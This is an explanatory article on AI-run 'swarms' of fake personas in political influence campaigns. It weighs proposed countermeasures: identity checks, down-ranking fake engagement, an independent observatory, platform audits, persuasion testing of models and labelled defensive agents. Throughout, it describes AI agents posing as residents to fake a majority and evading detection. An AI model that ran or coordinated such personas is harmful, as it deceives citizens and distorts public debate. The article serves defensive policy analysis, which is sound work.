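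Idena's rewards gave puppeteers an unusually direct way to make money, so renting might be rarer on a social network. But the case still raises serious doubts about periodic re-verification, which the *Science* paper proposes as a protection against hijacking. Regular checks can shut out someone who has stolen a phone, but they do little against an owner who takes part willingly, beyond making the operator keep paying.

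A credential also doesn't show who writes the posts. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could hand a verified account to an AI agent. Cyborg propaganda would pass every check because real people post it, so some operators would probably switch to it if invented people became expensive.

### Making fake engagement worth less

Schroeder and colleagues also want to cut what operators and sellers earn. They propose that platforms pay nothing for content spread by malicious swarms, give less weight to fake engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic.

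Withholding revenue would mainly hurt people who run fake accounts for money. The water firm wants votes, so it wouldn't miss a share of the advertising income. But it probably buys from sellers who depend on other customers. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that most of the material their purchased bots promoted was still non-political, such as cryptocurrency scams and advertising. If that business shrank, sellers might have to charge political customers more. Political demand may also matter to some sellers. One apparently Russian seller received about $265,000 in traceable cryptocurrency payments between September 2023 and October 2025, and its income fell sharply after the 2024 election year.

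If a platform withheld revenue from any post that a swarm had shared, the swarm's operator could deprive a journalist of income by having bots promote her work. This would be cheap, since €10 buys 156,000 fake views on X. The platform should instead subtract the fake activity and pay for the rest.

Ranking software could do the same by giving each like a weight of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the estimated probability that the account is fake. Suppose a post in favour of the water sale gets 300 likes from residents and 401 from personas, and a post against it gets 400 from residents. If the software assigns a *p* of 0.8 to each persona and 0.05 to each resident, the scores are:

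- For the sale: 300 × 0.95 + 401 × 0.2 = 365
- Against the sale: 400 × 0.95 = 380

The post against the sale now ranks higher, although it has 301 fewer likes, and the platform hasn't had to ban anyone. But a detector that makes more mistakes about one political community could still quietly push that community's posts down. The platform would also have to correct the displayed like counts, or readers would still see a false majority.

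Deleting fake accounts is no substitute for making them too expensive to run, because the engagement they produce can outlast them. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96% of the accounts that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues identified, yet about 70% of the purchased engagement remained after four weeks.

### Why a platform might keep some fakes

Platforms may have a financial reason to do less about fake accounts than they could. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform has a million real users who each bring in $10 a year. Each fake account adds $2, partly by inflating the figures advertisers see and by starting arguments that keep real people online. As fakes become more common, real users begin to leave.

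| Fake accounts | Gain from fakes | Real users who leave | Loss from departures | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 50,000 | $100,000 | 2,000 | $20,000 | +$80,000 |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | 10,000 | $100,000 | +$100,000 |
| 200,000 | $400,000 | 60,000 | $600,000 | −$200,000 |

Of these options, the platform earns most with 100,000 fakes, which is the kind of compromise that Schroeder and colleagues expect.

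If audited figures let advertisers stop paying for fake activity, and the gain from each account fell to $1, the most profitable option in the table would be 50,000 fakes, with a net gain of $30,000. The number would not fall to zero, because arguing with a persona can still keep a real person looking at advertisements.

The *Science* paper gives no direct evidence that any platform makes this calculation, and some companies are clearly moving the other way. Removal rates rose sharply in 2025, and bots can put advertisers off. PPC Land, a site about online marketing, described Reddit's new policy as a response to a threat to the quality of its advertising.

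Outsiders can't easily check how many fakes remain. Before he bought Twitter, Elon Musk accused it of tolerating fake accounts and commissioned the analysis company Cyabra to study its bots. Adler and colleagues could not find any published data or methods from that study, and they note that there is no standard way to compare platforms. Auditors would need to agree on one, because a company that reported only the bots it had found could improve its figures by searching less.

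## Who would watch for swarms and act on what they find?

If a platform can improve its figures by searching less, someone outside the company has to check them. Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of independent groups that would gather evidence of covert campaigns and publish what they could verify. They also want AI laboratories to test how persuasive their models are, outsiders to audit platforms, and the public to learn in advance how swarms work.

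### The AI Influence Observatory

The network's members would be academic groups, non-governmental organisations and multilateral institutions. They would agree on standards of evidence so that investigators in Brazil and Poland could compare cases. The network would collect only narrowly defined data, in ways that protected users' privacy. Approved researchers could study the data in "sandboxes", controlled systems for analysing sensitive data. Journalists, civil society groups and whistleblowers would supply information missing from the data.

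In the water referendum, a platform might see several hundred accounts start discussing burst pipes on the same day. That could be a real residents' campaign. But the evidence of a swarm would be very strong if a reporter found that nobody had ever met the plumber, and if a former employee handed over the firm's instructions to its agents.

The observatory would leave punishment to national or regional regulators. When a severe incident crossed borders, impartial international investigators would examine the claims and publish a verified report, which regulators could use to support penalties under their own laws. Separating investigation from punishment should make the reports easier to trust, but a report would achieve little if regulators chose not to act on it.

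The authors call domestic politicians some of the most prolific sources of manipulation, yet they describe verified reports only for cross-border cases. Under their plan, a local swarm like the water firm's might never lead to an official finding.

In their early draft, Schroeder and colleagues proposed a more centralised body with UN backing. It would have combined anonymised signals from platforms and AI developers with reports from civil society, then issued rapid warnings, ranking each incident by how certain its origin was and how much civic harm it might do. Delegates from member states would have taken turns on the board, alongside technologists, data engineers and civil society watchdogs.

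The authors don't explain why they dropped this design. One problem with it is that the board would sometimes have included governments that run influence operations. A network is harder for one government to control, though its members could reach conflicting verdicts on the same campaign. Governments would still be involved, because the published article ends by asking them to launch the network.

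### The nearest equivalents

There is no sign that anyone had set up the observatory by December 2026. In June, the announcement of Schroeder's EU DisinfoLab webinar, *From botnets to AI swarms*, still called it a "flagship proposal" and listed a shared classification of cases, a case repository and simulations among the things to develop.

The European Centre for Democratic Resilience comes closest to filling this role. It began work in February 2026 and in September started cooperating with Europe's main networks of disinformation researchers and fact-checkers (The Brussels Times, *EU takes aim at disinformation as new network bridges research and policy*, 2026). Other independent organisations have until 17 January 2027 to apply to join its Stakeholder Platform, which should be running by spring (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils new push against disinformation through democratic resilience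 platform*, 2026). EU members have also invited candidate countries to help develop shared methods of detecting foreign manipulation.

The Centre has some of the observatory's members and tasks, but it is an EU body that works closely with governments. TEPSA's *The European Centre for Democratic Resilience* (2026) warns that illiberal governments could co-opt it. Schroeder and colleagues suggest a similar regional approach in their paper on Africa. The African Union and two smaller blocs already coordinate election observation there and could add joint monitoring of AI-driven campaigns, although some of the governments involved might be running such campaigns themselves.

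National agencies have narrower powers. France's VIGINUM can detect foreign campaigns but can't remove content. During the 2026 local elections it flagged four incidents, and its partners blocked nearly 200 accounts, according to Alliance4Europe's *Making the National Centre for Information Defence (NCID) work* (2026). Sweden's agency may examine only foreign actors. It was Sweden's central bank that first spotted a recent network of AI-run accounts for hire on X, which supports the idea of taking evidence from many kinds of organisation. ("AI-run" does not establish that those accounts planned their own campaign.)

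A rule that limits an agency to foreign actors protects citizens from their own government, but investigators often can't tell at first who is behind a campaign. Before Romania's presidential election in November 2024, Telegram groups coached people to exploit TikTok's ranking system in favour of Călin Georgescu, whose account gained 98 million views in under three months. Alliance4Europe points out that people could see the manipulation without knowing who was running it. Romania's Constitutional Court later annulled the first round. Voters need evidence they can check for themselves when a court takes such a drastic step, and an independent observatory might provide it.

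### Finding campaigns is only half the job

Alliance4Europe argues that "Detection is not the gap". Its records suggest that investigators often find fake accounts and then wait for a platform to act.

| Election | What investigators found | What the platform did |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, 2025 | 279 X accounts posing as Polish voters | X had suspended four a month after the operation began |
| Hungary, 2026 | Items reported to Meta | Meta removed 73%, often within a day |
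| Hungary, 2026 | 15 identical Google advertisements | Google removed none |
| Sweden, 2026 | Videos on X that impersonated news organisations | X removed them after six days, when their audience had already peaked |
| Sweden, 2026 | 8,505 fake X accounts from a network for hire | X acted on fewer than 1% |

The group has an interest in this argument because it belongs to the response network that it wants Britain's planned National Centre for Information Defence to join. Its evidence also covers only campaigns that somebody found. A careful swarm could go unnoticed, so better detection would matter more against swarms than against these cruder campaigns.

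Still, the table shows a problem for an observatory that can only publish. More than 850,000 people saw the fake video about James Talarico in a day, and no international investigation could verify a case that quickly. A swarm that spent months joining local groups would give investigators more time. The observatory suits the slow campaigns described in the *Science* article better than the fast ones that Russia ran in 2026.

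### Audits and disclosure

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms or regulators to run swarm detectors all the time, with public audits to prevent misuse. The EU's Digital Services Act already gives regulators a starting point by putting the strictest duties on services that at least 10% of the EU's population, or about 45 million people, use each month. The European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list of these services in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

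These companies must assess the risks their services pose, including to elections, and outside auditors check their safeguards every year. The reports are public, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes them as long, legalistic and hard to understand. The companies also make the first assessment themselves. An auditor can confirm that a platform has a procedure for finding fake accounts without learning how many it misses. Planting harmless test swarms would be a much better way to find out.

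The authors would also require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and to give its owner a way to challenge mistakes. They do not specify whether the company would tell the public, a regulator or only the owner. The choice matters because a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of 999,000 real users would flag 9,990 people by mistake, and publishing their names would seriously harm them. A platform could instead tell each owner and an auditor at once, and tell the public only after an investigation.

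The early draft gave companies 24 hours to disclose whether users were dealing with a human or a machine. Platforms often don't know which it is, so the published version is more realistic.

Some laws put the duty on the operator. Since 2019 California has banned people from using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote. The imagined water firm's personas would clearly break such a rule. But the law doesn't require platforms to look for offenders, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to obey it. EU rules that took full effect in October 2025 require political advertisements to show who paid for them. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU. A persona's comment doesn't look like an advertisement, so a covert operator can ignore the labelling rule until someone proves who is paying.

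### Access to platform data

Independent researchers can't test any of this without data, which has become harder to get. Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Schroeder went further and told SINTEF that the major platforms have closed all the channels through which researchers' software collected data (Hestvik, 2026, *Researcher warns against the influence of malicious AI swarms*).

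Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give researchers access to data. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk that called this helpful but imperfect. *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (Executive Digest, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to meet its transparency and researcher access obligations, and gave it six months to carry the plan out. Researchers should know early in 2027 whether the plan has made a difference.

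Regulators also have trouble getting information. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands* that all three companies are contesting demands for data from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, and that X called Ofcom's request "the most burdensome" it had received from any regulator.

Researchers can sometimes work around the limits. Patrick Warren told Jackson and Hendrix that his team measured the spread of false stories about Zelenskyy mostly with tools that count posts containing certain words, and needed the full text of only a sample. Researchers can use such counts to see that a rumour is spreading, but to tell whether 400 accounts share an operator, they need to know what each account did and when.

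### Removing platforms from app stores

The harshest proposal is to remove rule-breaking platforms from advertising markets or app stores. Schroeder and colleagues present this as a way to replace promises with financial consequences and to address the danger that governments will use badly drafted rules to punish platforms selectively.

It only partly avoids that danger, because someone still has to decide which platforms have broken the rules. Apple and Google run the two main app stores, and Google also dominates online advertising, so they would gain power over rivals, including those that compete with Google's YouTube. Removing an app would also hurt users who had done nothing wrong. A fine that rose with the number of missed fakes would be easier to adjust and reverse, although a company can treat a small fine as a business cost.

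### Testing models before release

Under another proposal, leading AI laboratories would put their models through standard persuasion tests. The early draft would also have required them to publish the scores before releasing a model. The final article doesn't mention publishing scores and sets no pass mark. A pass mark would be hard to choose, since a model that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory can probably also persuade people to vote for a candidate.

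Earlier persuasion experiments suggest two ways a simple test would mislead. A small open model became about as persuasive as a leading commercial one after researchers used a second model to pick its best replies, so testing a model alone can underestimate how persuasive it could be. A score from long chatbot conversations can be too high for a persona posing as a neighbour, because AI lost its advantage over trained debaters when it had to write at human length and speed.

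A persuasion score also doesn't measure coordination, which distinguishes a swarm from a chatbot. Laboratories could test coordination with a system such as IO Factory, in which Olejnik and colleagues record each run's actors, objectives and limits on action, and who saw which posts. Testers could learn whether a model complies with a request to manage 1,000 fake voters and how well it coordinates them, although the simulated audience is a poor guide to human opinion.

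Companies' existing safeguards are uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic have banned users for running covert campaigns, and ChatGPT refused to help plan the attack on Sanae Takaichi. But when researchers tested several chatbots before the 2026 midterms, some produced realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to a passage from The Atlantic in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). Usage rules also do little to restrain someone who has downloaded an open model, and the operators who targeted Takaichi carried on without ChatGPT.

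### Warning people in advance

Prebunking means teaching people how a manipulation technique works before they meet it. The best-known large test is *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), by Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues. They made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false choices. In six controlled experiments with 6,464 people, the videos helped viewers recognise the techniques and tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones. They then ran the videos as YouTube advertisements and tested 22,632 users. Recognition of the techniques rose by about 5% on average.

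A small gain can be worthwhile when an advertisement reaches millions of people cheaply. But van der Linden also co-wrote the swarm article, and the experiments tested a different problem. The videos teach people to notice manipulative arguments, whereas a swarm could post calm, accurate comments and deceive readers only about how many people were making them. Prebunking against swarms would have to teach people that comment threads are an unreliable guide to public opinion. A good test would measure whether they still overestimated support for a view after seeing a fake majority.

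Another option is to prompt people to think about accuracy when they are about to share something. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence from Kenya and Nigeria that such prompts made people less willing to share misinformation about COVID-19. These prompts, too, address false claims and would do little about fake personas posing as a crowd.

Warnings can also backfire. The authors acknowledged in the early draft that attackers could exploit the alertness that prebunking creates to spread more doubt. They left this out of the published article, although it fits their concern about people dismissing real users as bots. A warning should therefore give people something practical to do, such as looking for a proper survey, instead of just telling them to trust no one.

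### Defensive agents

One proposal, which the authors call "perhaps the most perilous countermeasure", is to use AI agents against campaigns that get past the other defences. The agents would answer with accurate information, warn the targeted community and teach people about the tactics. Their messages would carry watermarks and clear labels showing who sent them.

Because governments could abuse defensive agents, Schroeder and colleagues would allow them only under independent oversight and public criteria. They also want the agents to intervene only where someone has detected and verified manipulation, but they suggest using them to prepare communities before a campaign takes hold, when there is nothing to verify. That early use could easily become routine government messaging. Limiting the agents to verified manipulation is safer, even if they sometimes respond late.

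The Science paper cites the experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, in which GPT-4 Turbo weakened belief in conspiracy theories, to show both that agents could do this work at scale and how dangerous AI persuasion could be. The experiment is better evidence for conversations that people choose to have than for labelled replies under a post, which many readers would scroll past.

The authors doubt that well-meaning swarms would work as an alternative defense. Platforms tend to reward outrage, fear and group loyalty, which manipulators willingly use, so a careful correction spreads less. Honest defenders also can't pretend to be other people or exploit emotional weaknesses without giving up the principles they are defending.

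Using secret personas to counter a swarm would also make it harder to learn what people think. In the water referendum, 300 of the 1,000 residents who have spoken support the sale and 700 oppose it. If the council secretly creates 600 personas against the sale, the firm needs 1,001 personas to regain its majority, with 1,301 apparent supporters against 1,300 apparent opponents. About 62% of the accounts are then fake, and nobody can tell from the debate what the town thinks, even if everything the council posted was true. Labelled agents avoid this problem because nobody counts them as residents. For the same reason, they can't outnumber a false majority and can only tell people that it is false.

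### Who could be trusted with these powers?

Almost all these measures would give someone new power over political speech. The paper on Africa gives examples of governments misusing such power. Ethiopia's government has organised a "media army", paid activists and influencers, and used the language of fact-checking in its own messages. During Uganda's 2021 election, the authorities blocked social media after government-linked accounts were removed. A state observatory in either country could have labelled the opposition as a swarm.

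Schroeder and colleagues reply that defenders would judge how accounts behave, not whether their posts are true. That does little to reassure critics who worry about surveillance, because a detector that scans all live traffic has to record which accounts act together. Those records could expose a network of dissidents even if nobody read their posts. The other proposed safeguards, including narrow data collection and independent audits, therefore matter more than the promise to ignore content. In the paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues add that people who post under false names need strong legal protection against exposure.

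Promises about how a monitoring body will work may not win over critics. When Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the new information defence centre in September 2026, people online soon called it a "Ministry of Truth", though the government had still not defined its remit two months later. Critics had used the same name for the US disinformation board that Nina Jankowicz led in 2022, which the US government dissolved within four months.

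The US government has largely stopped watching for election manipulation. In 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran an election war room, exchanged intelligence with state and local officials, and warned the public about foreign disinformation. According to a New York Times report in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the agency was set to be largely absent on election day in 2026. CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* reports that the administration has cut thousands of workers whose jobs involved election security.

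The US government has also pressured efforts abroad. Before a European conference on disinformation in October 2026, the State Department urged EU countries and Canada to withdraw their support, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's protest letter, *Civil society calls on the European Parliament to condemn pressures on #Disinfo2026* (2026). One panel was about the United States as a source of foreign manipulation. Several sponsors removed their logos, and the EU's diplomatic service publicly distanced itself from the event, though the French government remained a sponsor. An observatory that relied on a few public funders would be open to the same pressure. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government is also joining Musk's attempt to overturn a €120 million EU fine on X for breaking transparency rules.

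Lukasz Olejnik and Jankowicz both took the original warning seriously but see little will to act on it. The warning's authors largely agree, and fear that technology companies will avoid offending powerful parties. They would target the money involved and apply the rules to parties, officeholders and their contractors as well as foreign operators.

That would help, but legislators would have to pass most of those rules, and some legislators benefit from the manipulation. Advertisers are in a better position to start. Without a new law, they could refuse to pay any platform that didn't let an independent auditor count its fake accounts.
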